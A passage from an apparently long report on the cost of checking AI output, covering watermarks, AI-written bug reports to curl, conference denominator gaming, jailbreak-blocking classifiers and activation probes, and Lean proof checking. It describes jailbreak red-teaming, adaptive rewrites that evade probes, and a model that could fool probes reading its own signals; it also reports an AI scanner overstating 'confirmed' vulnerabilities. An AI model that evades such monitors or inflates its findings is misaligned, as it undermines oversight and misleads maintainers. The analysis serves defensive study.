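The company that generates an item can make it much easier to check by adding a *watermark*, a hidden pattern that a matching program can read. Google's version, SynthID, covers images, audio, video and text. In an image, the pattern is a set of pixel changes too small for people to see.

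A text watermark works through the choice of words. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer et al., 2023) describes a simple version. Before each word, a secret key divides the vocabulary into a favoured part and the rest, and the model becomes slightly more likely to choose a word from the favoured part. If that part is half the vocabulary, about half the words in an unmarked text should be favoured. A share of 60% would arise by chance in about one in 430 unmarked texts of 200 words, and in about one in 30,000 of 400 words. Someone with the key only has to count the favoured words, so the check takes almost no computation.

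SynthID's text watermark uses a more elaborate form of the same idea. Dathathri and colleagues (2024) tested it on nearly 20 million responses from Google's chatbot Gemini, and users rated marked and unmarked responses about equally. Watermarks partly answer the argument of Sadasivan and colleagues, because text that looks entirely human to anyone without the key can still be easy to recognise for anyone with it. But Sadasivan and colleagues point out that rewriting a text can remove its watermark.

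*C2PA*, a standard developed by a coalition of technology and media companies, uses signed records instead of hidden patterns. A camera or editing program computes a hash of the file, the same kind of fingerprint that antivirus programs use. It adds a record of when and how it made or changed the file, and signs both with a secret key. Anyone can use the signer's public certificate to check that the record is genuine and that the file still matches it. The record can show that a picture came from a particular camera, which helps a photographer who is falsely accused of faking it. It doesn't show that the scene was real, since a camera will sign a picture of a staged event too. Many websites discard the record when a user uploads a file.

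Reading a watermark costs very little. Resemble AI charges 0.05 cents to add its own watermark and 0.02 cents to read it, compared with 3.5 cents to run its image detector. A platform could check every upload for watermarks and run its detector only on those without one, as in the cascades described earlier.

Deceivers can avoid watermarks by choosing a generator that doesn't add them. If 95% of the AI images on a platform carried a watermark (an invented figure), checking for watermarks would identify most of the harmless images and perhaps none of the deceptive ones. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* makes this objection and adds that anyone who runs an open-source model has full access to its watermarking scheme. A missing watermark is therefore poor evidence that a picture is genuine, and users who learn to rely on watermarks may trust unmarked fakes more than before.

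Signed records can avoid this problem if the checker accepts only signed files. An insurer could require customers to photograph damage with an app that signs each picture. It would then not need to recognise fakes from every possible generator, but it would turn away honest customers who can't use the app. A newspaper that receives pictures from strangers in a war zone would lose much of its news under such a rule.

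### Brandolini's law

In 2013 the Italian programmer Alberto Brandolini proposed that refuting nonsense takes an order of magnitude more energy than producing it. People now call this *Brandolini's law* and often cite it to argue that AI-generated falsehoods will overwhelm those who try to correct them.

The law doesn't hold for automatic detection. At AI or Not's price, checking a ten-second video costs less than a tenth of what Google charges to make one, whereas checking a page of text with Pangram can cost over 700 times as much as generating it. A detector also estimates only whether a machine made the item, which doesn't refute it.

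A factor of ten is far too low for human fact-checkers. A person can type a false claim in a minute, and a fact-checker who spends an eight-hour day on it works 480 times as long. This was already true before language models. AI has made more difference to pictures, which used to take skill to fake. At the prices above, a $320 fact-check costs about 9,500 times as much as a generated image.

Reverse image search, one of the cheapest ways to refute a false picture, also fails on AI images. Many misleading pictures are old photographs with a new caption, and the search can find the original. Hive charges 0.3 cents per search, a tenth of the price of a new image from Google. A newly generated picture has no original to find, just as a new malware variant has no fingerprint on an antivirus company's list.

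One fact-check can cover every copy of a claim. If the same false story appears in 100,000 posts, the $320 fact-check costs about 0.3 cents per post. Generating a new picture for each post doesn't help the deceiver much, because the fact-check addresses the story rather than the picture. But corrections often reach fewer people than the original claim, so the saving depends on whether platforms attach them to the copies.

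Fact-checkers can also ignore most falsehoods, because most never find an audience. If one fake image in 1,000 spreads widely (an invented share), the deceiver pays about $34 for each one that does, and the fact-check costs roughly ten times as much. That ratio happens to match Brandolini's figure, but it depends on the invented share. People who can't wait to see which items spread are worse off. For example, software volunteers who receive AI-written bug reports have to read each one in case it describes a real flaw.

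## AI-written bug reports and the volunteers who check them

curl is a free program that transfers data over the internet. It runs in phones, cars, televisions and game consoles, and its founder, Daniel Stenberg, estimates that up to 30 billion copies are in use. A team of seven maintainers checks reports of security flaws in it, and some of them have only a few hours a week for curl. Stenberg has described in blog posts and weekly emails how AI changed this work. They are one person's account, but he has counted the reports throughout.

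### Three or four people per report

The sender of a report describes a fault in the code and claims that an attacker could exploit it, for example to run commands on someone else's computer. The team must find out whether the fault exists and whether it endangers anybody. Many reported faults are ordinary bugs, and some are behaviour that the documentation warns about. For a real vulnerability, the team also grades its severity, writes a fix, identifies the affected versions and publishes an advisory. Each vulnerability gets a *CVE*, a number in a public catalogue of known security flaws.

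In July 2025, Stenberg wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* that every report took up the time of three or four people, for 30 minutes to three hours each. That is 1.5 to 12 hours of skilled work, worth about $110 to $900 at the $75 an hour assumed earlier for a malware analyst. Someone who asks a chatbot to find a flaw in curl and submits the answer might spend ten minutes (an invented figure). The team would spend 9 to 72 times as long on the report as its sender did.

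In the first half of 2025, about 20% of the reports were what Stenberg calls AI slop, worthless machine-written text, and only about 5% identified a real vulnerability. In earlier years about one in six did, according to *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026), an account of a talk by Stenberg. If each report takes 1.5 to 12 hours to check, the team used to spend 9 to 72 hours on reports for each vulnerability it confirmed, and spent 30 to 240 hours at the 2025 rate.

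Recognisable AI slop accounts for only part of the decline. Excluding it would raise the confirmed share from 5% to just over 6%. Most of the other reports were also wrong or trivial. Stenberg suspected that AI had written many of them but couldn't be sure.

Some false reports were convincing enough to waste a lot of time. In May 2025 someone reported a flaw in curl's handling of HTTP/3, a recent version of the protocol that web browsers use. The report included a supposed demonstration and output from a debugger, a tool for watching a program as it runs. But the function supposedly at fault did not exist in curl, and the debugger output was made up.

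### Declarations, bans and ridicule

curl had paid for reports of real vulnerabilities since 2019, at rates from $500 for a minor one to $10,000 for a critical one. By July 2025 it had paid just over $90,000 for 81 vulnerabilities, or about $1,100 each. The rewards also made careless reports worth sending. If ten minutes of the sender's time is worth $2, the smallest reward covers the cost even if only one report in 250 succeeds. But not everyone was after money, and Stenberg thought many senders sincerely believed that they were helping.

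He first tried requiring senders to declare whether they had used AI. Three or four said they had, and then people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open a new account the next day. HackerOne, the website that handled the reports, lowered the reputation score of anyone who sent a bad one, which meant little to a newcomer.

Public ridicule worked somewhat better but did not stop the reports. It also hurt the people ridiculed. In his weekly email, *Daniel's week*, on 16 January 2026, Stenberg described a long discussion with a sender who accused him of ruining their professional life. He thought this was exaggerated but accepted that some offenders might be teenagers who had made a single mistake.

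Others suggested charging a fee that the project would return if the report was good, like the refundable bonds once proposed for email. Stenberg expected a fee to reduce the number of reports but thought it was hostile for an open project. Neither curl nor HackerOne had a way to collect the money.

Early that January, seven reports arrived within 16 hours. Some identified real bugs, but none identified a vulnerability. The project stopped paying rewards at the start of February and moved its reports from HackerOne to GitHub, the site that hosts its code. Fewer reports arrived at first, but *Daniel's week* of 12 February 2026 notes that AI slop had already reached the new inbox. The move was a mistake, and *curl security moves again* (Stenberg, 2026) announced a return to HackerOne from 1 March, still without rewards.

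False reports largely disappeared from then on. In *High-Quality Chaos* (April 2026), Stenberg reported that the team was confirming 15 to 16% of reports as vulnerabilities, a rate at least as high as before the AI slop began. Almost every sender now used AI, and most of the reports were good.

Stenberg did not think that ending the rewards had worked, although the timing suggests it did. When someone asked what the project had changed, he replied, posting as bagder (2026), "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". People from more than 20 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told him they saw the same trend. His poll was informal, but these projects are unlikely to have all changed their reward schemes in the same few weeks. Better AI tools are therefore the more likely cause, although the lack of a reward may have kept some careless senders away. The project also received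 more good reports after it stopped paying, so it did not need rewards to attract them.

### Better reports, more work

Better reports did not reduce the team's workload. When Stenberg wrote *The pressure* in the spring of 2026, the team was receiving more than one report per day, twice the rate of 2025. That implies about 3.5 a week in 2025, consistent with the three or four Stenberg mentioned in Help Net Security's *Behind the scenes of cURL with its founder*. The table applies the 5% confirmation rate from the first half of 2025 to the whole year.

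| | 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports per week | 3.5 | 7 |
| Confirmed as vulnerabilities | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| Not confirmed | 3.3 | 5.9 |
| Hours of checking, at 1.5 to 12 per report | 5–42 | 11–84 |

A larger share of the reports was right, but the total had doubled, so the team also had more wrong ones to deal with. The wrong reports were harder to dismiss, too. A maintainer can close a report about a nonexistent function as soon as a search fails to find it, but a typical unconfirmed report in 2026 described something curl really does, so somebody had to decide whether it could harm anyone. According to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*, about 43% of the reports earlier in 2026 described ordinary bugs, which the team still had to fix.

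The number of confirmed vulnerabilities rose about sixfold, and each one needs a fix and an advisory. According to *Daniel's week* of 12 June 2026, 18 were waiting for the next release. Stenberg was spending almost all his working days on reports, and his wife had begun to worry about his hours. He felt he couldn't ignore the reports because attackers could use the same AI tools to find the same flaws.

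The reports had also become longer. *Daniel's week* of 27 December 2025 records one from that week that ran to 736 lines. Stenberg now asks senders to begin with a short paragraph in their own words, partly because anyone who can't write one probably hasn't understood the problem.

### Five "confirmed" vulnerabilities

The curl team also uses AI to look for flaws. In the autumn of 2025, the team checked 809 possible problems found with AI tools from the companies ZeroPath and Aisle. About 15% were real problems that it fixed, according to *Daniel's week* of 17 October 2025, so it checked roughly seven findings for every fix.

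In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it considered so good at finding security flaws that it gave only selected organisations access. Someone with access ran it on curl's 178,000 lines of code and sent the curl team the results, which Stenberg (2026) describes in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*. The model listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities". According to its report, it had rechecked every finding against the code. After several hours of work, the team agreed with one of the five, a low-severity flaw. Of the other four, three were behaviour that the documentation already described and one was an ordinary bug.

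The model also listed about 20 ordinary bugs, almost all of them real. It seems to have been good at working out what the code does but worse at judging whether that amounts to a vulnerability, although five findings are too few to measure how often it errs. Whether something is a vulnerability depends on the code, what curl's developers have promised, and how other programs use curl. A list of 22 issues from Trail of Bits, a security firm working with OpenAI, had also produced only one confirmed vulnerability by mid-June.

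### A month without reports

The project then stopped accepting vulnerability reports from 1 July to 3 August, as Stenberg had announced in *curl summer of bliss* (2026). Only customers with a paid support contract could still get help with security problems. Organisations that issue CVE numbers, as curl does, must respond to some critical flaws within 72 hours, and Stenberg accepted the risk of missing that deadline.

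In *What the bliss taught us* (2026), he wrote that the break may have been the project's best decision in a long while. The maintainers felt relieved within days and returned to work they had neglected. No emergency occurred, and no company bought a support contract to get through the month, which he took as a sign that commercial users weren't worried. He did not know whether attackers had gained an advantage, but said he would be surprised if they had.

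The maintainers expected many reports when they reopened, but they received only seven in the first week, including one confirmed low-severity vulnerability (*Daniel's week*, 8 August 2026). The following week was also quiet, apart from one piece of AI slop, and the project banned its sender (*Daniel's week*, 14 August 2026). By early September, however, the team again had a long queue, most of it from Aisle (*Daniel's week*, 5 September 2026).

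In terms of the cost formula, the closure cut the cost of review (e·r) to almost nothing for a month but allowed more damage from undiscovered flaws (m·L). At that spring's rate, the team would have received about 35 reports in the five weeks and confirmed five or six vulnerabilities, probably all of low or medium severity.

The timing was also fortunate. On 15 September an Anthropic researcher reported curl's most serious flaw since 2023. In rare circumstances, the flaw could let a malicious server run its own code on a computer uploading a file to it. The team confirmed the flaw within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks. If the researcher had found it at the beginning of July, the report would have waited a month.

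Since 26 October, the project has asked people to report low- or medium-severity flaws publicly on GitHub, and keeps only the more serious ones private. The maintainers can quickly tell that over 90% of reports belong in the public group. Stenberg does not expect the change to reduce the work per report, but outsiders can now help with it. However, attackers can also read about a minor flaw before most users have the fix. The team has also become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability, so it spends less time writing advisories for flaws that are unlikely to affect anyone.

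Meanwhile the team had signed up for OSS-Scanner, a service in which Anthropic uses AI to search important open-source programs for flaws. On 5 November, it emailed the team 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once. The team confirmed five (11%) and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three others were not bugs, and the fix proposed for the last would have created the vulnerability it was meant to remove. The scanner had therefore found real faults in 41 of the 45 cases, but had greatly overstated how many were vulnerabilities. When Stenberg wrote about the results, 11 of the bugs still needed fixing, and he was considering leaving the programme if future findings were equally minor.

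### Demonstrations that the checker can run

A sender can save the team much of the work by including a *reproducer*, a small program that triggers the flaw. A maintainer can run it to see whether the flaw exists. The team also needs a reproducer to understand the flaw and test the fix, so a maintainer has to write one if the sender doesn't. The report of the serious flaw in September came with a complete environment for reproducing it, which Stenberg praised.

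Writing a reproducer used to be one of the hardest parts of reporting a flaw. Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* that with AI it takes "a prompt or two". The team can therefore reasonably demand one, because honest senders can produce it with little effort, while a sender who has imagined a flaw will have trouble triggering it. The team does have to run the reproducer itself. The false HTTP/3 report included debugger output, but a language model can invent such text as easily as the rest of a report.

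A reproducer shows that a reported behavior occurs, but not that it matters. OSS-Scanner supplied reproducers with its 45 findings, but the team still had to judge each one. Stenberg complains that AI models often combine curl's options in ways that no real program would. A reproducer for such a case can work even though no user is at risk. Some of the findings came with a proposed fix, but a person usually had to write a better one.

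Faster checking may not reduce the total work if the number of reports also grows. If reproducers halved the time needed to check each report, the doubling in reports between 2025 and spring 2026 would have cancelled the saving. The tools that write reproducers also find more flaws to report, while the number of people who know curl well enough to judge them has hardly changed.

### Papers at $2.33 each

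Academic peer review also depends on unpaid experts. Shan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Academic Conferences are Potentially Facing Denominator Gaming*, argue that someone could flood a conference with AI-written papers without wanting any of them accepted. Many conferences accept a similar share of submissions each year. If the organisers keep to that share, extra bad papers create extra places, which go to papers written by people. With a usual acceptance rate α, N_h human papers and N_a AI papers that all fail, the acceptance rate for human papers becomes

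**α·(1 + N_a/N_h)**

If a conference keeps accepting 25% of submissions and rejects every AI paper, adding one AI paper for every ten human ones would raise the acceptance rate for human papers to 27.5%.

Shan and colleagues put the cost of generating a paper at $2.33. The figure is out of date because it comes from earlier research with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They estimate that submitting the paper automatically adds less than a dollar. If three reviewers spend three hours each on it (invented figures), the review takes nine hours of expert time. At $75 an hour, that time is worth $675, about 200 times the cost of producing and submitting the paper.

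The paper makes an argument about what could happen and does not measure what has happened. The team tested the process once, by submitting a generated paper and promptly withdrawing it. Organisers who noticed thousands of worthless submissions could also accept a smaller share of papers that year.

The attacker would also get little for the money, because the attack helps every human author equally. At a conference with 30,000 human submissions, raising the acceptance rate from 25% to 27.5% would take 3,000 AI papers and cost about $10,000. An attacker with ten papers of their own would gain a quarter of an acceptance on average, at a cost of $40,000 per extra accepted paper. Submitting the same AI papers to several conferences would lower that cost, as Shan and colleagues point out, but reviewers are probably more likely to receive large numbers of AI-written papers from authors who hope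 to get them accepted. Those authors don't need an elaborate scheme, and like many of the people who sent false reports to curl, they may believe their work is good.

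## Classifiers that screen chatbot conversations

Companies that run chatbots also receive dishonest requests, but they can have a second model check them instead of a volunteer. Some users want instructions for a chemical weapon or help breaking into computers. Developers train their models to refuse, but users can get around this training with a *jailbreak*, a way of wording a request so that the model answers anyway. Many developers therefore add a *classifier*, which reads the conversation and blocks it if it looks harmful. Mail providers can reject most spam by the sender's address without reading it, but a dangerous request can come from any account, so the classifier has to read every conversation.

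Anthropic has published how much its classifiers cost to run, how often they refuse real requests and how long paid testers took to get past them. These are the most complete figures for any case in which one model checks another.

### Nineteen thousand tokens read, six hundred written

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, sampled 1,000 exchanges between users and Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. The average exchange had 607 output tokens and 19,323 input tokens, presumably because the input included earlier messages and attached documents. At the time, Anthropic charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model the classifiers protected, so the average exchange cost 6.7 cents.

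A classifier must read the same 19,930 tokens but can output its verdict in a single token. If it reasons in words first, it writes about 480 more. At the prices of the time, including 80 cents per million input tokens for the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, the options compare as follows.

| Classifier | Cost per exchange | Added to the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, with reasoning | 6.7 cents | 100% |
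| Same model, verdict only | 6.0 cents | 89% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, verdict only | 1.6 cents | 24% |

The last row matches the 23.7% that Sharma and colleagues published for their system. The first row is consistent with the warning from Kramár and colleagues that checking everything with an equally capable model could double the cost.

Most of the saving comes from using a smaller model. Leaving out the reasoning saves only about a tenth, because reading made up 86% of the guarded model's bill. The balance would be different for a chatbot that wrote long answers to short questions. If it read 500 tokens and wrote 2,000, a classifier of the same size that only read would add 24% to the chatbot's bill.

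Reading is cheaper per token because of how the hardware works. To write a token, a chip fetches the model's parameters from memory, uses them once for each user it is serving, and then fetches them all again for the next token. When the text already exists, the chip can fetch the parameters once and apply them to thousands of tokens together. Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026), in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, measured how expensive writing is on a current Nvidia chip running a small model. With one user, each written token took 994 millijoules, over 1,000 times the energy of the arithmetic itself. Sharing the chip among 16 users cut this to 347 millijoules, but each user then waited three times as long per token. (Both work for a company that is designing a rival chip for small models.)

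A classifier's cost also depends on how much of the conversation it rereads. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) calculates a monitor's cost by multiplying the tokens it reads and writes by their prices, and notes that prices vary about tenfold between small and large models. Over 20 messages of equal length, a monitor that rereads the whole conversation after every message reads 10.5 times as much as one that reads only each new message, unless it can store its earlier work.

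### How small can the checker be?

A small classifier saves money only if it catches enough harmful content. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* compares a 20-billion-parameter classifier with GPT-5, the company's leading model in 2025, on two public tests of harmful content. GPT-5 had no clear advantage. Its F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were 79.8% and 81.0%, compared with 82.9% and 79.9% for the small classifier.

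Some kinds of misuse are harder for small models to detect. In one test from *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, monitors that followed the conversation message by message had an AUROC of at least 0.90 even with a 2-billion-parameter model. In another test, the AUROC of the better of two designs fell from 0.98 with a 27-billion-parameter model to 0.81 with a 2-billion-parameter model, and the other design performed poorly at every size.

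OpenRouter lists *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b*, OpenAI's small classifier, at 7.5 cents per million tokens read and 30 cents per million written. At those prices, reading the average Claude exchange and writing 250 tokens of reasoning costs about 0.16 cents, or $1,600 per million exchanges.

The developer is paying partly for flexibility. The classifier works from a policy written in ordinary language, so the developer can change the rules without retraining it. But according to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can still perform better. Training such a classifier is a fixed cost. If training cost $100,000 (an invented figure) and the trained classifier cost almost nothing to run, the developer would recover the money after about 64 million exchanges.

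OpenAI uses a similar reasoning model internally. The company often launches products with strict policies and a lot of checking, then adjusts the policies as it learns what users do. In some launches, safety reasoning used up to 16% of total computing. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, small, fast classifiers select which content goes to the reasoning model.

### Reading the model's own signals

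An activation probe doesn't need to process the conversation separately, because it uses values that the model it monitors already computes. The simplest kind, a *linear probe*, calculates its score as a weighted sum of these values.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compare the computation needed for a probe and a separate classifier, using Google's open Gemma models. A linear probe that uses every layer of the 27-billion-parameter version needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running the 4-billion-parameter version as a separate classifier needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) puts the ratio between separate monitors and probes at about a million. The ratio depends on how many layers the probe uses and how large the other monitor is, but the probe accounts for a negligible share of the computation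 either way.

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), a study of probes on AI agents, found little sign that copying the internal values out of the model slows it down. The study reports no measurable delay when the model handled one request at a time, and a 0.067% delay when it handled eight together.

The simplest probes score each token separately and can miss a meaning that depends on several parts of a text. Researchers have found ways to give them more context with little extra computation. *Prompted to Discriminate* follows the user's message with a 29-token instruction to classify it, and runs the probe at the end of that instruction. The model has already read the message, so it only has to process 29 more tokens. Many recent models contain a small component that speeds up writing by guessing the model's next words. Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov (2026), in *Speculative Probing*,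 reuse this component to classify the conversation, which requires some extra training input but almost no additional computation when the model runs.

### The 2025 version

Anthropic calls its system *Constitutional Classifiers* because it starts from a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden subjects. A language model writes training examples for each subject, so the company can add a new subject without collecting examples by hand. The 2025 version had one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. The output classifier updated its score with every token and could stop an answer before it was complete.

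A classifier that stops an answer partway through can still let harmful information out. Sharma and colleagues cut off 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts at the point where the classifier would have stopped them, and found that 117 already contained harmful information.

The 23.7% overhead and the best-known safety result come from different systems. Human testers attacked a prototype whose classifiers were as large as the model they guarded. None of their reports contained even half-detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions, but the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for a usable product. The team then built the version with the 23.7% overhead, which needs less compute than the prototype, and tested it only with automated attacks. It blocked 95% of them, compared with 14% for the model on its own.

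The cheaper version raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points. That is only about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, so the true increase could easily be 50% smaller or larger.

### A fortieth of the cost

Cunningham and colleagues first replaced the separate input and output classifiers with a single *exchange classifier*, which judges an answer together with the question that produced it. Testers found it harder to get past, but it cost 50% more to run. The team then turned to a cascade.

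In the team's first cascade, the first stage cost about a third as much as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic. If the second stage costs 1 per exchange, the cascade formula from the first section gives a total of 0.333 + 0.1 = 0.433, and the first stage accounts for 77% of it. Escalating less traffic would therefore save little. Halving the escalated share would lower the total by only 12%, and escalating nothing would lower it by 23%.

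To reduce total compute further, the team had to make the first stage use less, so it put a linear probe there. The probe uses almost no compute and escalated about 5.5% of traffic, which brings the total down from 0.433 to 0.055, a factor of 7.9. Cunningham and colleagues report a roughly eightfold reduction.

| System | Relative computing cost | Refusals on real traffic | Serious flaws per 1,000 test queries |
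|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 0.0187 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 0.0089 |
| Small model, then larger model | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.0088 |
| Probe, then probe and model together | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.0051 |

The final system uses about a fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier (3.5 against 150) and about a twenty-ninth as much as the older design in the first row. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* estimates that the final system would add roughly 1% to the compute Claude Opus 4 uses.

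Cascading produced only part of these savings. Moving from the exchange classifier to the first cascade cut compute by a factor of 5.4, but a newer second-stage model and more efficient software had cut it by a factor of three before the team added a first stage.

The first section's calculation of what a second check adds assumed that the second check doesn't repeat the first one's mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues tested this assumption on jailbreak attempts. The probe's scores agreed less closely with a separate classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other, which suggests that the probe picks up different signs of trouble. For escalated exchanges, the final system therefore averages the probe's score with the classifier's, giving the two almost equal weight.

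### What a refusal costs

A first stage that only escalates exchanges can raise many false alarms without annoying users. The probe escalated 55,000 exchanges in a million, and the system refused 500. If the company had refused everything the probe flagged, it would have turned away about 110 times as many exchanges.

Anthropic describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%, but the two figures come from different samples of traffic, and the original classifiers used a different list of forbidden subjects. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design and ran it on real traffic, it refused 0.073% of that traffic, so the like-for-like drop is about a third. The final system refuses more than either of the two designs immediately before it.

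Even at a refusal rate of 0.05%, most refusals are probably mistakes. If one exchange in 100,000 were a real attempt to get help with a weapon (an invented figure) and the system caught every attempt, only 10 of the 500 refusals in a million exchanges would be correct, a precision of 2%. That many false alarms would overwhelm a team of human reviewers, but this system decides automatically, and a wrong refusal usually delays a user by a minute or two.

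The minutes lost to wrong refusals now cost more than the computing. At 2025 prices, screening a million exchanges cost about $16,000 with the first version and would cost about $560 with a system that needed 3.5% as much computing. If each wrong refusal costs the user and the company a combined $2 (also an invented figure), 500 of them cost $1,000.

The average also doesn't show which users are refused most. If 1% of exchanges were about biology or chemistry (another invented figure) and all the refusals were in that group, one in 20 of those exchanges would be refused. Claude Fable 5, a newer Anthropic model, had this problem in 2026, when its classifiers downgraded the service on so many harmless biology questions that the company adjusted the classifiers in August. IT之家's *Anthropic优化Claude Fable 5模型生物安全机制，减少85%误拦截* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the company's figure of 85% fewer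 downgrades. The model still restricts specialist biology and drug development, where a wrong refusal can delay legitimate research.

### Google's probes

Google DeepMind has put similar probes into its Gemini models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Such requests are harder to tell apart from harmless ones than requests about weapons are, because defenders ask many of the same questions as attackers, and programmers routinely ask similar ones.

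Kramár and colleagues compared the probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a mid-sized language model, acting as the classifier. They rated each by a weighted error rate that counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a miss, because harmful requests are rare. Flash scored 2.04%. The probe they selected scored 2.64% and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much. The probe wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary short requests, and Flash wrongly flagged 0.3%. Both missed 8.6% of short harmful requests.

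Combining the two in the cascade described in the first section gave the best results, beating Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. The team reports the lowest error when Flash handles about 8% of requests.

These two figures probably describe different settings. The probe costs almost nothing, so the cascade's cost depends mainly on the share of requests it passes to Flash. Passing on 8% should cost about a twelfth as much as using Flash for everything. A fiftieth of the cost would mean passing on about 2%, unless those requests are much shorter than average. An appendix gives about 3%, not 8%, for the lowest-error setting. The cascade is cheap at any of these rates, but its advantage in accuracy is less certain because the margins of error for most settings overlap.

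### A hundred and thirty thousand dollars per flaw

An attacker mostly needs time to get past the classifiers. Anthropic paid outside testers to look for jailbreaks, and the hours they spent give a rough estimate of how much.

In the first programme, 183 active testers spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the prototype, although the estimate could be off by a third or more. Anthropic paid $95,000, or about $20 an hour. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final version of the newer system and made 198,000 attempts. They found one serious flaw, meaning an attack that got reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. No attack worked on all eight.

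At $75 an hour, the wage assumed earlier for a malware analyst, 1,736 hours cost about $130,000. The person who found the flaw needed only 30 hours, worth $2,250, but the cost per success has to include the time of everyone who failed. The $130,000 total comes to about 66 cents per attempt. Screening one exchange costs the developer about 0.06 cents, based on the earlier figures, so an attempt costs as much as screening about 1,200 exchanges. If fewer than one exchange in 1,200 is an attack, the developer spends more on screening than the attackers spend on their attempts.

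A jailbreak, like a malware builder, is a fixed cost for the attacker. Once someone finds one, others can use it at little expense until the developer notices and trains the classifier against it. A $130,000 jailbreak shared among 1,000 users costs $130 per user.

The flaw rates in the table are limited evidence of steady progress because they are based on very few flaws. Testers found 13 in the oldest design, two in the exchange classifier, five in the first cascade and one in the final system. If the final system were no stronger than the oldest design, testers would still find one flaw or none in 198,000 attempts about 12% of the time. Anthropic also changed the rewards and half the questions between programmes.

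The hours testers spent can understate or overstate the effort a real attacker would need. Testers in the first programme learned which of their answers had reached the required level of detail, which a real attacker without expert knowledge could not easily judge. They could also keep trying, while an ordinary user who triggered the classifier thousands of times would risk losing the account. More skilled attackers, however, may need less time. No one in the paid programme found an attack that worked on all eight questions against the first cascade, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools. As AI takes over more of the search for attacks, the hours people spend will become a poorer measure of the resources an attack requires.

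### Unfamiliar inputs

Probes can fail on inputs that differ from their training examples. In the Gemini study, a simple linear probe trained on short requests missed 14% of short harmful requests but 99% of those in very long inputs, because it averages its scores over the whole text and a few harmful lines barely change the average. The redesigned probe that the team selected missed only 3% of the long ones, but it missed 26% of attacks that developed over several messages, twice as many as Flash missed.

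The false alarm rate can also change on new data. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* set alarm thresholds in three settings that should have kept false alarms below 10%. A fourth setting had only 23 independent harmless examples, too few to set a threshold. When the thresholds were applied to new data, the actual rates were 2%, 9% and 19%. A developer may therefore have to pay for twice as many escalations as it budgeted for.

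Attackers who adapt are a bigger problem than unfamiliar subjects or formats. Kramár and colleagues automatically rewrote harmful requests and kept the versions that still drew harmful answers. The selected probe missed 42% of these and Flash missed 21%. The team concludes that its methods do not significantly reduce the success of these attackers, and cites other researchers who doubt that any current defence can. The probes can still cheaply catch people who don't try very hard, who may well be the majority.

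The adversary in all these tests is a user, who can choose the model's input but cannot directly control the signals inside it. Anthropic argues that this makes a probe harder to fool than a classifier that reads only text. The argument is weaker when the possible adversary is the model itself, because the model produces the signals that the probe reads.

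## Checking the work of a system stronger than the checker

A classifier can block a request for help with a chemical weapon just by recognising the subject, and a small model can often do that for a large one. Checking that a piece of work is correct can take as much skill as doing it, and a trusted monitor is usually less capable than the model it watches. How much this matters depends on the kind of work. In mathematics, a program that could not have found a proof can still check it, even if the proof is too long for anyone to read.

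### A checker that doesn't need talent

*Lean* is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. A Lean proof spells out every step, including those a mathematician would skip as obvious. Lean's *kernel*, a fairly small program, checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed logical rules and rejects the proof if any step doesn't.

Finding a proof is hard because there are endless possible next steps and most of them don't help. A proof assistant's kernel only has to check the steps the author chose, so a more capable author, whether a person or an AI model, gains no advantage over it unless the kernel has a bug.

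On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with the company's model Claude, and it was about 17 million lines of Lean code. The next day Lean's users and developers certified it as correct in a Lean community blog post, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). By then dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independently written kernels had accepted the proof.

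The checking took very little computing. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records how long two of these kernels took on large university machines. The table compares the cost of their work, at 5 cents per processor thread per hour, with the cost of a mathematician who reads one line every ten seconds for $75 an hour. All three figures are invented.

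| Check | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel *con-leche*, full proof | 3 min 15 s on 64 threads | $0.17 |
| Kernel *nanoda*, full proof | 27 min 42 s on 80 threads | $1.85 |
| Person reading the 76,000-line version | 211 hours | $15,800 |
| Person reading all 17 million lines | 47,000 hours | $3.5 million |

The first two rows leave out compiling 175,187 files beforehand and the time of the people who ran the checks. Even so, checking took less effort relative to the difficulty of the work than in any other case in this report.

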